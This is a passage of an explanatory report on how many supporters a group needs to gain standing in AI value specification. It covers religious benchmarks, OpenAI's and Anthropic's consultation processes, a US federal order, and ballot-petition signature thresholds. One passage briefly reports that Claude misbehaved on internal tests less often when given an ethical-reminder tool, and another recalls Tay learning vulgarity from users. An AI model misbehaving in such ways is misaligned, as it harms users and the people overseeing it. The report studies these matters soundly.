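# Threshold Requirements for Collective Standing in AI Value Specification

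## What collective standing means and what a threshold does

Collective standing is a group's entitlement, as a group, to a say in a decision that affects its members. The decisions here concern value specification, in which developers use written rules, training data and human feedback to set how an AI system behaves where people's values differ. A threshold is the minimum number or share of people a group must show to gain a given form of standing. States set thresholds for ballot petitions, union recognition and the registration of religions. Organised groups now make requests of AI developers that raise the same question of how many supporters are enough.

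One such request came in May 2026 from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), a project of researchers at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. They complained that chatbots leave religion out of answers where many people would expect it. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), Americans rated religion as relevant to questions about grief 59% of the time, while the models mentioned it 16% of the time. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mild remedy, in which a chatbot could mention prayer or clergy as one possible source of help, or ask whether the user would like advice from a religious perspective. CEFE-AI (2026) says it has no wish to proselytise.

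The survey does not show that a developer would be obliged to agree. Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 US adults to rate questions that might come up "between two ordinary people", so the answers concern human conversation and not chatbots. The average rating was near the middle of the scale, at "maybe". The final benchmark also kept only the 150 questions, out of 343, on which people and models differed most. David Wingate, the lead researcher, made a second appeal to numbers in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), saying that 75% of the world's population has a religious identity. But nobody has counted how many people want the change.

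Even a perfect survey would leave the developer free to reject the results. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes feedback forms, public critiques and "democratic inputs" as sources of changes to the company's rules, but final approval stays with its own staff. Under that arrangement, a consortium has the same entitlement as a single user, which is to send feedback.

### How a developer specifies values

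The most visible layer is a published behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers, as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, uses its constitution directly in training, to generate example data and rank responses.

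The underlying method is training on feedback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those picks. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. In the constitutional variant, an AI picks the better answer, guided by written principles.

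The method assumes that all raters' judgments come from one true scoring function, plus noise. Suppose a user is grieving, and 90 of 100 raters prefer a secular answer while 10 prefer one that mentions prayer. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A 90% preference gives a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2 points, in favour of the secular answer. The harder training pushes the chatbot towards higher scores, the less the ten raters' preference affects its answers. In a two-way choice like this one, the procedure comes close to applying a threshold of one half, even though nobody decided that one half was the right threshold.

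Training and documents together produce a system's defaults, meaning how it behaves when neither the user nor the deploying business has asked for something else. OpenAI separates defaults from hard rules, which no user or business can override, and ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that runs from OpenAI through developers to users. Some defaults, such as tone, may shift with context, while others, such as objectivity, change only on explicit instruction. Anthropic's scheme is similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists constraints that nobody can override and lets businesses change many of the model's defaults on political and social topics.

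A bereaved Catholic can already tell a chatbot about her faith in its custom instructions, and a company that builds a prayer app can instruct the model to talk about prayer. Neither needs anyone's permission. The consortium wants the default changed, and its researchers tested that default by sending their questions with no prior instructions. Group claims matter most for defaults because one setting applies to everyone who has not chosen another.

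### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies three decisions in building society's values into a machine. The first, standing, is whose views to include. The second, measurement, is how to find out what those views are, for instance by votes, surveys or observed behaviour. The third, aggregation, is how to combine them into the single view that the machine acts on.

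Decisions about who has standing and how to measure their values can each change the outcome. If a self-driving car learns its speed from its passengers, the people who breathe its exhaust have no standing. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the studies measured them in different ways.

For aggregation, Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

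| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff drops C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. The results form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the method discards the narrowest win, A over B, and elects B. If A is "mention faith", B is "ask first" and C is "leave it out", each method selects a different policy from the same 23 people's rankings.

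Baum argues that a developer cannot hand these decisions to the AI. A process can deliberate about who should take part in it, but somebody has to set it up, and the set-up shapes what it concludes. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The best-known proposal for letting the AI decide is coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they were as smart as the AI. Baum replies that the designer must still decide whose wishes to extrapolate, whether people reflect alone or together, how long they get, and what happens to the contradictions that remain.

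AI systems have become far more capable since Baum wrote, and the argument has held up. Greater capability helps most with measurement, since a good model can interview a million people, but it does little to settle who has standing. OpenAI concedes that although intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." In a related argument, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that designers who pool people's preferences still make moral commitments, but in other parts of the process, where they are often hidden.

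### What a group claim adds

Baum defines standing for individuals, who have it if the process includes their ethical views. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to mean something similar when he said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, as quoted in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). With collective standing, a group also gets a say, while its members keep their individual say.

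Collective standing matters most to people who would otherwise be outvoted every time. If a tradition's followers make up 4% of raters, they can take part in every comparison without ever changing a default. Baum calls the general danger "tyranny of the majority" and cites the US Senate, which gives each state two seats regardless of population, as an institution designed to guard against it.

A group can also detect patterns that its members cannot see individually. Another of the consortium's studies tested advice about religious conversion, and Baylor University reports that nearly every model leaned against Jehovah's Witnesses and towards Catholicism. An organisation can find such a pattern by collecting and comparing thousands of answers, but a Witness who gets one lukewarm answer has no way to know that it is part of one.

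A body that knows a religious tradition could also explain what ratings, such as a thumbs-up on an answer, cannot convey. The anthropologist Webb Keane argues, in the same Associated Press story that ABC News republished, that treating religion as a rule book suits the scriptural, mostly Abrahamic faiths but distorts others, in which ritual and relationships may matter more. His point also raises a concern about such bodies, because a few leaders who summarise their faith for engineers may oversimplify how most adherents live it.

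One objection to collective standing is that a group's members have already been counted as individuals. Counting them again as a group gives them more influence than equally numerous people who never organised. The US Senate has a similar defect, since a resident of a small state has a larger share of it than a resident of a large one. The way a group's boundary is drawn can also decide the result, as it does when politicians redraw electoral districts. And a small group can be the loudest. In Baum's account, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned its vulgarity from a "vocal minority" who kept talking to it. These objections don't rule out collective standing, but they are a good reason to ask a group for evidence before granting it.

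### Hearing, weight and accommodation

How much evidence to require depends on what the group would get. The weakest form of collective standing is a hearing, in which the developer must consider the group's request and answer it. A hearing is more than a meeting because the group can insist on it. Anthropic has met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it chose whom to invite, and a group it had not invited could not have insisted on a meeting.

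Weight is a stronger form of standing, in which the group's preferences enter the aggregation separately. If 50 of 1,000 raters belong to one small church, they have 5% of the influence in a single pool. If the developer instead sorts the raters into ten groups, one of them the church, tallies each group separately and averages the results, the church has 10%. Someone then has to justify both the number of groups and the choice of groups.

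Accommodation is the strongest form because it requires the system's behaviour to change. The change may apply to everyone, as when the default answer about grief begins to mention faith, or only to members. Wingate raised the second version with an audience in Athens, asking whether a model that knows you are a Buddhist helps you "be the best Buddhist you can be" (Deseret News, 2026). *FaithfulBench* (2026) tests roughly this across eight traditions, by checking whether an AI counsellor holds to what the user's own faith treats as binding when the user pushes back.

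A changed default also affects the answers the atheist widow gets. Axios points out that more religion can feel like proselytising, while constant silence makes secularism the default. Accommodation for members doesn't change the widow's answers, so the case for a high threshold is much weaker. It does reduce privacy, because the system needs information about the user's beliefs.

### The five parts of a threshold

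Any threshold, whether in a petition law or an AI company's rules, has five parts. One is the number, and disputes that seem to be about the number are often about one of the other four.

| Part | Some options for the grief request |
|---|---|
| What it unlocks | A reasoned reply, a separate tally, or a new default |
| Who counts as a supporter | Anyone with a religious identity, or only people who want chatbots to mention faith |
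| Number or share | 100,000 people, or 1% |
| Denominator | All users, users in one country, or users who ask about grief |
| How the developer verifies support | Random survey, signed petition, or membership rolls |

The denominator is the population against which the developer measures a group's share. A church might have 3 million members who use a chatbot, nearly all of them in one country. If the product has 600 million users worldwide, the church's members are 0.5% of them. If 100 million of those users live in the church's home country, its members are nearly 3% of users there. Under a 1% rule, the church would meet the threshold if the developer counted only users in that country, but not if it counted users worldwide.

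The number may come from habit, bargaining or a formula. Voting theory has such a formula in justified representation, a fairness condition that guarantees representation to every sufficiently like-minded group above a computed size. Whatever the number's source, a developer has no threshold if it leaves the parts unspecified. Askell and Carlsmith write that, where full neutrality is out of reach, Anthropic aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". That is a sensible aspiration, but it specifies no share or denominator, so no group could use it to show that the company had passed that group over.

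### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can admit a group that lacks real support or exclude one that has it. Both errors happen because a developer has to infer support from signatures, survey answers or membership claims, which are imperfect evidence of it.

Suppose a developer wants to admit any group that at least 5% of users truly support, and surveys 400 randomly chosen users to check. A group with 4% support should fail, and one with 6% should pass. If the developer admits every group that reaches 5% in the survey, chance alone lets the weaker group in about 18% of the time and keeps the stronger one out about 17% of the time. Raising the survey pass mark to 6% to guard against impostors means the weaker group gets in only about 3% of the time, but the stronger one is kept out about 47% of the time.

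Better measurement can reduce both error rates. With 1,600 respondents and the pass mark back at 5%, they fall to roughly 3% and 4%. Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other, but it doesn't have to, so spending money on verification can do more good than arguing about the pass mark. Stricter checks involve a similar trade-off, however. Requiring supporters to prove their identity prevents people from signing twice, but it also excludes members of a persecuted sect who will not put their names on a list.

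Whether it is worse to recognize a sham group or to turn away a real one depends on what a group gains by meeting the threshold. The threshold for a hearing can be low, because hearing a sham group wastes some staff time, while refusing to hear a real one may hide a fault that nobody else would have reported. The threshold for changing a default should be higher, because a change made for a sham group alters the answers for every user who kept the default settings.

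## How group preferences reach AI developers now

AI developers learn what groups want mainly by surveying individuals, inviting people to meetings, reading research on their products by organised groups, and dealing with government customers. None of these routes has a stated threshold for how much support is enough, so the developer decides case by case.

A group that wants a rule changed also needs to know what the rule is, and often it can't find out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, found no detailed behaviour specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. People who dislike those models' answers can complain about them, but can't cite a specific rule for the company to change.

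### OpenAI's collective alignment study

The most detailed account of a survey is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and added their own.

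OpenAI generated three of the four answers to cover different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. This range matters because people can only rank the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper accompanying a preference dataset from Meta, reports that prompting a model for deliberately different answers makes training methods much better at learning preferences that vary between people.

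The participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it using a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers according to its interpretation of the Spec. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

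An average of 80% can hide a small group that disagrees with most of the rules. Suppose 950 of 1,000 participants agree with the ranker 82% of the time, while the other 50, who share a faith, agree only 42% of the time. The overall average is still 80%. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, the ranker predicts those 50 people's orderings less accurately than a coin toss. A real group may be harder to detect, since a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

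OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, which was that people would want the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read every response when there are many participants.

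The automated method favours majorities. In the example above, a change that lifts the 50 believers' agreement from 42% to 82% adds two points to the overall average. If the change also lowers everyone else's agreement by three points, the overall average falls by almost a point, and the method discards the change. OpenAI said it concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements among participants for later work.

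OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not show. LLMBase, a website that covers AI, reports that one adopted change clarified which political discourse the Spec allows. OpenAI refused a request for more tailored political content, despite substantial support, because such content could be used to target individuals politically on a large scale. It deferred a request to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development.

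The reason for refusing tailored political content is a good one, because a participant who compares four answers to a single request cannot see what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests. But OpenAI did not say how much support would have outweighed the risk, so supporters cannot know whether they fell just short or whether no amount of support would have been enough. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant, which it lists among the study's limitations.

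### Anthropic's dialogues with religious groups

Anthropic began with communities instead of a sample of individuals. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, which it posted in May 2026, describes meetings with clergy, ethicists and other thinkers. It reports that more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups took part but does not list them. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at Notre Dame, attended one of the meetings with Christians of several denominations. She told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that staff first explained their models in plain language. The guests then responded, addressing questions that ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read. Sullivan found the discussion more rigorous than her discussions with other technology companies.

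Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, rather than to align it with the worldview of any one tradition. It also hopes to learn from its guests how good character forms. One session, with scholars who work on neuroscience and character, led to an experiment in which Claude could call a tool in the middle of a task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, although Anthropic does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The scholars influenced the company because they had a useful idea, regardless of how many people they spoke for.

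Webb Keane objects that treating religion as a rule book favours scriptural faiths and distorts others. His objection also applies to the choice of guests. Anthropic's interest in character rather than rules partly answers it. But the company started with communities that have "a long tradition of thinking about virtue", and that description fits faiths with a written moral philosophy better than those made up mostly of ceremonies and duties to kin, though followers of both use chatbots.

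Consultation can also blur the traditions it includes. Religions contradict one another, so a developer that tries to respect them all may settle on statements too general for any believer to recognise as their own. *FaithfulBench* cites a 2026 Catholic case study in which models reduced distinct theological claims to generalised perspectives. The study examined the models' answers, so it does not show that consultation caused the problem. But it suggests that a developer should ask the people it consults to check the model's answers about their faith as well as discuss ethics.

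Other critics doubt the companies' motives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Brian Boyd, who handles relations with faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, as seeing "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach alongside some earnest questioning. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the outreach a distraction at best. Publishing a list of the groups would ease some of this suspicion with little effort, because outsiders could see who was missing. Access is already visibly uneven. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have all met with the Vatican, which has a diplomatic service to receive them, while most religions do not.

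### The faith consortium and its benchmark

Four universities with ties to particular faiths formed the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) uninvited. Brigham Young University (BYU) is Latter-day Saint, Baylor is Baptist, Notre Dame is Catholic and Yeshiva is Jewish (Religion News Service, *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say*, 2026). BYU does most of the work and employs ten of the 16 people who wrote the paper on omitted religion. No Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or avowedly secular university was among the founders. The consortium knows this is a weakness, and in slides from June 2026 it called for a broader coalition of traditions for "coverage & legitimacy". It also asked its audience what one thing they would change about AI behaviour.

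The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and Benchmarks* describes a method of testing models and publishing the scores. The steps, in order, are research, evaluation tools, public leaderboards, and collaboration with the companies. Groups can do the testing without anyone's permission. The method works even when a developer has published no behaviour document, because the benchmark measures the model's answers.

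The consortium released three studies in 2026. One is the survey-based paper by Wingate and colleagues. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examines conversion advice, and *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026) reviews the literature.

| Subject | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted religion | 27 models, 150 questions; 1,125 US adults gave 11,250 ratings | Models mentioned religion in about 8% of answers |
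| Conversion advice | 20 models, 14 religions, 3,640 answers | Every model favoured some religions over others |
| Research on bias | More than 12,000 papers | 0.2% addressed religious bias |

The AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark, used in the first study, gives an answer full marks if it mentions any religion, religious practice or religious leader, and even a suggestion to meditate can count. The models' low score is striking under such a lenient standard, but the researchers chose the questions in a way that makes a low score likely. They began with 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations and told a language model to keep only questions to which a strong answer "would likely be incomplete if it ignored religion" or similar beliefs. They added questions from partner organisations, and then kept the 150 with the widest gap between people and models. The 8% therefore describes the questions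 on which models do worst by this measure, not personal questions in general.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to infer a preference from an expectation. GPT-5.4's answer to a question about the age of the universe gave a figure of about 13.8 billion years and did not mention religion. Survey respondents had given that question an expectation score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of them probably meant that religion tends to come up when people discuss the origin of the universe. It is much less clear that they want a chatbot to include a creation story in its answer.

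In the study of conversion advice, researchers told each model that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. They tested all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions, counting atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its scores on a sample of 28 answers closely matched those of six human raters. Anthropic's models discouraged conversion on average, while other companies' models tended to encourage it. Testing both directions controls for this general tendency, which cannot explain why a model would support joining a religion more than leaving it.

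Averaged over the 20 models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism were treated most favourably, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least favourably. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for the Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower. But for most religions, the results varied between models. More than three-quarters of the models leaned the same way on only five of the 14. Buddhism looks evenly treated in the average because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while four other models, including Grok 4.20, strongly disfavoured it. A Buddhist organisation would therefore have a case against only some developers, and would need to present evidence for each product separately.

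Israelsen and colleagues do not call every such difference a bias. Some religions do not seek or accept converts, and some make heavy demands on members or their families. When a simulated Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report high psychological costs of leaving and that the organisation has "serious documented problems". Whether the warning is fair depends on the evidence about the organisation, not on how many members it has, so the Witnesses should not need to meet a threshold to have it checked. No comparable fact settles whether an answer about grief should mention prayer, so the number of people who want it to is a much better guide.

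The religions that the models treated worst have no university in the consortium. The researchers deserve credit for publishing those results anyway, and their work shows that a group can benefit when others press its claims. But this depends on goodwill, and if atheists and the consortium's churches ever wanted opposite things from a chatbot, atheists would have to find their own researchers.

Such research takes money and skill. The B. H. Roberts Foundation and a research endowment paid for the omission study, which needed a professional survey panel. Scholars of other traditions have built tests too. *JaleesBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI assistants as spiritual company, cites one with 10,013 multiple-choice questions on Islam and another on Islamic law in which the best model got only 68% right. A small sect without a university's support is unlikely to produce anything similar, even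 if models describe it very badly.

The consortium's broadest argument rests on the 75% of the world's population who have a religious identity. Wingate said in BYU's announcement that developers have no reason not to build AI that supports people in what matters to them. A share of 75% would pass almost any threshold, but it combines people whose faiths disagree about what a chatbot should tell the bereaved, and most of them have never heard of the consortium. A rival coalition could use the same 75% to argue for chatbots that leave religion to the clergy unless the user raises it, because many believers might prefer that.

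BYU's announcement of the omission paper also made a stronger claim than the paper itself. The paper explicitly does not treat its results as evidence of anti-religious bias. But in the announcement, published on the date given on the paper, co-author John Paul Kimes of Notre Dame spoke of AI that "actively excludes religious voices". Developers who want to know what a group has shown should therefore read the study before the press release.

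### The US order on ideological neutrality

Governments influence developers as customers. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order also called for guidance that would let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations.

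The order covers federal purchases, not the chatbots that companies sell to the public, although a company may find it simpler to train one model for both markets. It gives no group standing. The order does not require developers that sell to the government to consult anyone, count a group's supporters or answer its requests, even those with overwhelming public support.

The order may, however, limit which requests a developer can grant. If a user says that she is Catholic and the chatbot then talks about prayer, that is allowed because the user prompted it. It is less clear whether a developer could, at a church's request, make the chatbot mention prayer to everyone by default. An official could see that default as an ideological judgment, and the developer's best protection would be to disclose it. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a request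 from a racial or sexual minority might meet more resistance in a federal product than a similar request from a church, whatever the size of either group.

### Whether any developer has an admission rule

Other exercises have collected opinions on a larger scale or in more detail. Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons between answers, made by people in five countries. OpenAI later built a dataset called CoVal from the rankings and criteria of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, and presents it as a tool for studying disagreement without assuming a single correct answer. An outside organisation could search such data for a pattern that affects its members. Anthropic had already sought public input in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, and planned further meetings with legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions.

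None of the companies' accounts of these exercises includes a rule under which an organised group could qualify for a hearing, let alone for weight or accommodation. OpenAI did publish an entry condition for its 2025 study, the ability to read English, but it applied to individuals. Set against the five parts of a threshold, the routes have these gaps:

| Part | OpenAI's survey | Anthropic's dialogues | Consortium's benchmark | US order |
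|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Internal review of a proposal | A meeting | Publicity, with no duty to reply | Nothing for groups |
| Who counts as a supporter | A participant who ranks answers differently from the Spec | Unstated | Anyone who expects religion in an answer, or has a religious identity | Not applicable |
| Number or share | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | None |
| Denominator | The people OpenAI recruited | Unstated | US adults, or the world's population | None |
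| How the developer verifies support | Rankings and written reasons | Unstated | Unstated | None |

None of these processes sets a numerical threshold, though that would not be the hardest part to supply. OpenAI had a defined group of participants and a record of each one's preferences. Before looking at the results, it could have promised to respond publicly to any disagreement with the Spec shared by, say, 60% of participants. Setting the figure in advance would have prevented the company from choosing one that suited the response it wanted to give.

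Anthropic would also need to decide what makes a community a group, whether a denomination counts separately from its religion, and who may speak for believers who have no clergy. The consortium faced the same problem when it chose its 14 religions. It counted Catholics, evangelicals and mainline Protestants separately and Sunni and Shiite Muslims separately, but treated Hindus as one group. It left out Eastern Orthodox and historically Black Protestant churches so that Christian denominations would not dominate the comparison. That choice is reasonable in a study, but as an admission rule it would have excluded millions of Orthodox Christians because other Christians were already on the list.

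## Signature thresholds for ballots and petitions

No AI developer has published a rule for admitting group requests, but states have admitted proposals by counting signatures for more than a century. In 1891, Switzerland introduced the popular initiative, which lets citizens who collect enough signatures force a national vote on changing the constitution. The signatures only secure the vote, and voters then decide whether to make the change.

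Besides the five parts of any threshold, a signature threshold has a time limit. Who may sign often depends on what the signatures can achieve. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Der Bund kurz erklärt* (2026) explains that anyone in Switzerland can submit an ordinary petition, including teenagers and people without a Swiss passport, but a petition is only a request. Only people with the right to vote may sign a popular initiative, which can lead to a change in the constitution.

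### Three ways to set the number

Switzerland requires organisers of a popular initiative to collect a fixed number of signatures, 100,000 within 18 months, according to the government's information site ch.ch. Parliament can accept the proposal, reject it or add a counter-proposal, but a national vote follows in every case (Swissinfo, *People’s initiative*). The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs puts the electorate at about 5.6 million, so the threshold is about 1.8% of voters. Organisers know the number before they start, but it becomes a smaller share as the electorate grows. Switzerland raised the number from 50,000 to 100,000 some years after women gained the federal vote in 1971.

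The time limit can matter as much as the number of signatures. Swiss citizens can also force a vote on a new law with only 50,000 signatures, but they have just 100 days to collect them, according to Swissinfo. They must average 500 a day, compared with about 180 for an initiative.

California sets its signature thresholds as a share of the votes cast in a past election for governor. For the 2026 ballot, which used the 2022 vote, a constitutional amendment needed 8%, or 874,641 valid signatures (California Secretary of State, 2026). An ordinary statute needed 5%, or 546,651. These figures equal 4.0% and 2.5% of registered voters, according to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*.

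A percentage threshold adjusts automatically, though not always in a sensible direction. The number of Californians voting for governor fell from nearly 12.5 million in 2018 to 10.9 million in 2022, so the number of signatures required for an amendment fell from about 997,000 to 874,641. Over the same period, the number of registered voters rose from 19.7 million to 21.9 million. Low turnout made it easier to get an amendment on the ballot, even though a successful one would bind more people. California voted for a governor again in November 2026, so the threshold will change for later petitions.

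The European Citizens' Initiative, which lets citizens ask the European Commission to propose an EU law, has both a total and a geographic threshold. *Regulation (EU) 2019/788* (2019) requires organisers to collect one million signatures within 12 months, a little under 0.3% of the roughly 360 million people who could vote in the 2024 European elections. They must also reach a minimum number of signatures in each of at least a quarter of the member states, currently seven countries.

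Each country's minimum number of signatures is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the total number of seats. Germany has 96 of the 720 seats, so its minimum is 69,120, while Malta has six and needs 4,320. Small countries have more seats per head, so the minimum is about 0.8% of Malta's population but less than 0.1% of Germany's. An early proposal would have set the minimum at 0.2% of the population in every country. The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament objected that the roughly 1,000 signatures needed in Luxembourg would be much easier to collect than the equivalent in a large country.

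Under the formula, the minimums rose when the Parliament grew from 705 seats to 720 in July 2024 (European Commission, *New minimum numbers of valid signatures per Member State*, 2024). Germany's went up by 1,440 signatures, although it still had 96 seats.

The spread rule is also weaker than it sounds, because it excludes purely national campaigns but does not require broad European support. The six lowest national minimums (Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia) add up to only 30,960 signatures. A campaign that met them could collect the other 969,040 in Germany and still qualify, with 97% of its signatures from one country.

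| Petition | Signatures | Share of electorate | Time allowed | What success unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss popular initiative | 100,000 | 1.8% | 18 months | National vote on the constitution |
| Swiss referendum on a new law | 50,000 | 0.9% | 100 days | National vote on the law |
| California statute | 546,651 | 2.5% | About 6 months | State vote |
| California constitutional amendment | 874,641 | 4.0% | About 6 months | State vote |
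| European Citizens' Initiative | 1,000,000 | About 0.3% | 12 months | Public hearing and reasoned reply |

The European initiative has the lowest share and gives successful organisers the least, only a hearing and a public reply. The Commission meets them within a month of submission, and the Parliament holds a public hearing within three months. Within six months of publishing the initiative, the Commission must state publicly what it will do, if anything, and why. Even with this low share, the European Commission's *ECI Infographic 2025* (2025) counts only 11 successful initiatives between 2012 and 2025.

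California also has a lower threshold for a public hearing. Once a campaign has a quarter of the signatures it needs, or 218,661 for an amendment, its proponents must certify this under penalty of perjury, according to the California Secretary of State. Legislative committees then hold a hearing on the proposal based on this certification, before officials have checked any signatures.

A campaign that collects the required number of signatures also gains some bargaining power. Proponents in California can withdraw an eligible measure until 131 days before the election, so they can offer to drop it if the legislature passes a law they like. Some petitions may therefore succeed without a ballot vote.

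### When a threshold becomes exclusion

A state can set a threshold so high that no new group ever meets it. In two cases about how candidates get onto the ballot, the US Supreme Court considered how demanding a requirement can be before it becomes unreasonable.

In *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Ohio's ballot rules. To appear on the November ballot, a new party had to file 433,100 signatures by 7 February, equal to 15% of the votes in the last election for governor. Supporters of George Wallace, a former governor of Alabama, founded a party in January 1968 and collected more than 450,000 signatures in six months, but missed the deadline. Ohio also required new parties to hold elaborate primary elections, and it allowed neither independent candidates nor write-in votes. The Republicans and Democrats kept their places on the ballot by winning 10% of the vote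 and needed no signatures.

The Court held that these laws, taken together, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Ohio had argued that a two-party system encourages compromise, and the Court answered that the laws protected two particular parties. Ohio also wanted winners to have majority support, but the Court reasoned that new parties could not grow from one election to the next if they had to be big enough to win before they could appear on the ballot. Long and confusing ballots were another concern, but 42 states required signatures from 1% of the electorate or less and had seen no significant problem.

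Three years later, in *Jenness v. Fortson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that required candidates outside the main parties to collect signatures, within 180 days, from 5% of the people eligible to vote at the last election for the office. The Court accepted that a state may ask for a "significant modicum of support" before printing a candidate's name on the ballot, to avoid confusion and deception. Georgia also had a later deadline, counted write-in votes and recognised independent candidates. Voters could sign as many petitions as they liked, without promising to vote for anyone.

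Ohio's 15% and Georgia's 5% are closer than they look, because Ohio's was a share of votes cast and Georgia's was a share of everyone eligible to vote. If 60% of eligible voters took part, Georgia's threshold would equal 8.3% of the votes cast. The Court did not explain why 5% was acceptable, and it conceded that many states required less. It judged all of Georgia's rules for getting on the ballot together, including the alternatives to the petition.

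Its evidence that the Georgia route was open is less convincing. Two candidates had recently qualified by petition, one of them Wallace, and each went on to win more votes in the state than any rival. Their success shows that very popular candidates could qualify, but it is little evidence of whether small parties could. The plaintiffs included nominees of one such party, the Socialist Workers Party.

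Neither ruling removes the problem that lawmakers set the thresholds for petitions that may overturn their own decisions. *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026) describes how legislators, largely in Republican-run states, made the initiative process harder after voters had used it to protect abortion rights and expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In November 2026, voters in Missouri and Montana responded by passing amendments, by margins of 20 and 30 percentage points, that made direct democracy a fundamental right. Courts there must now apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review, to new hurdles for initiative campaigns.

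### Checking signatures by random sample

Officials cannot cheaply check a million signatures one by one, so California has them check a sample and estimate the rest. State law, as published by FindLaw, requires each county that receives more than 500 signatures to sample at least 500 of them or 3%, whichever is greater. The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* sets out the calculation. For a petition with 100,000 signatures, it works as follows:

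1. Officials count every signature, valid or not, and get 100,000.
2. A computer picks 3% of them at random, which is 3,000.
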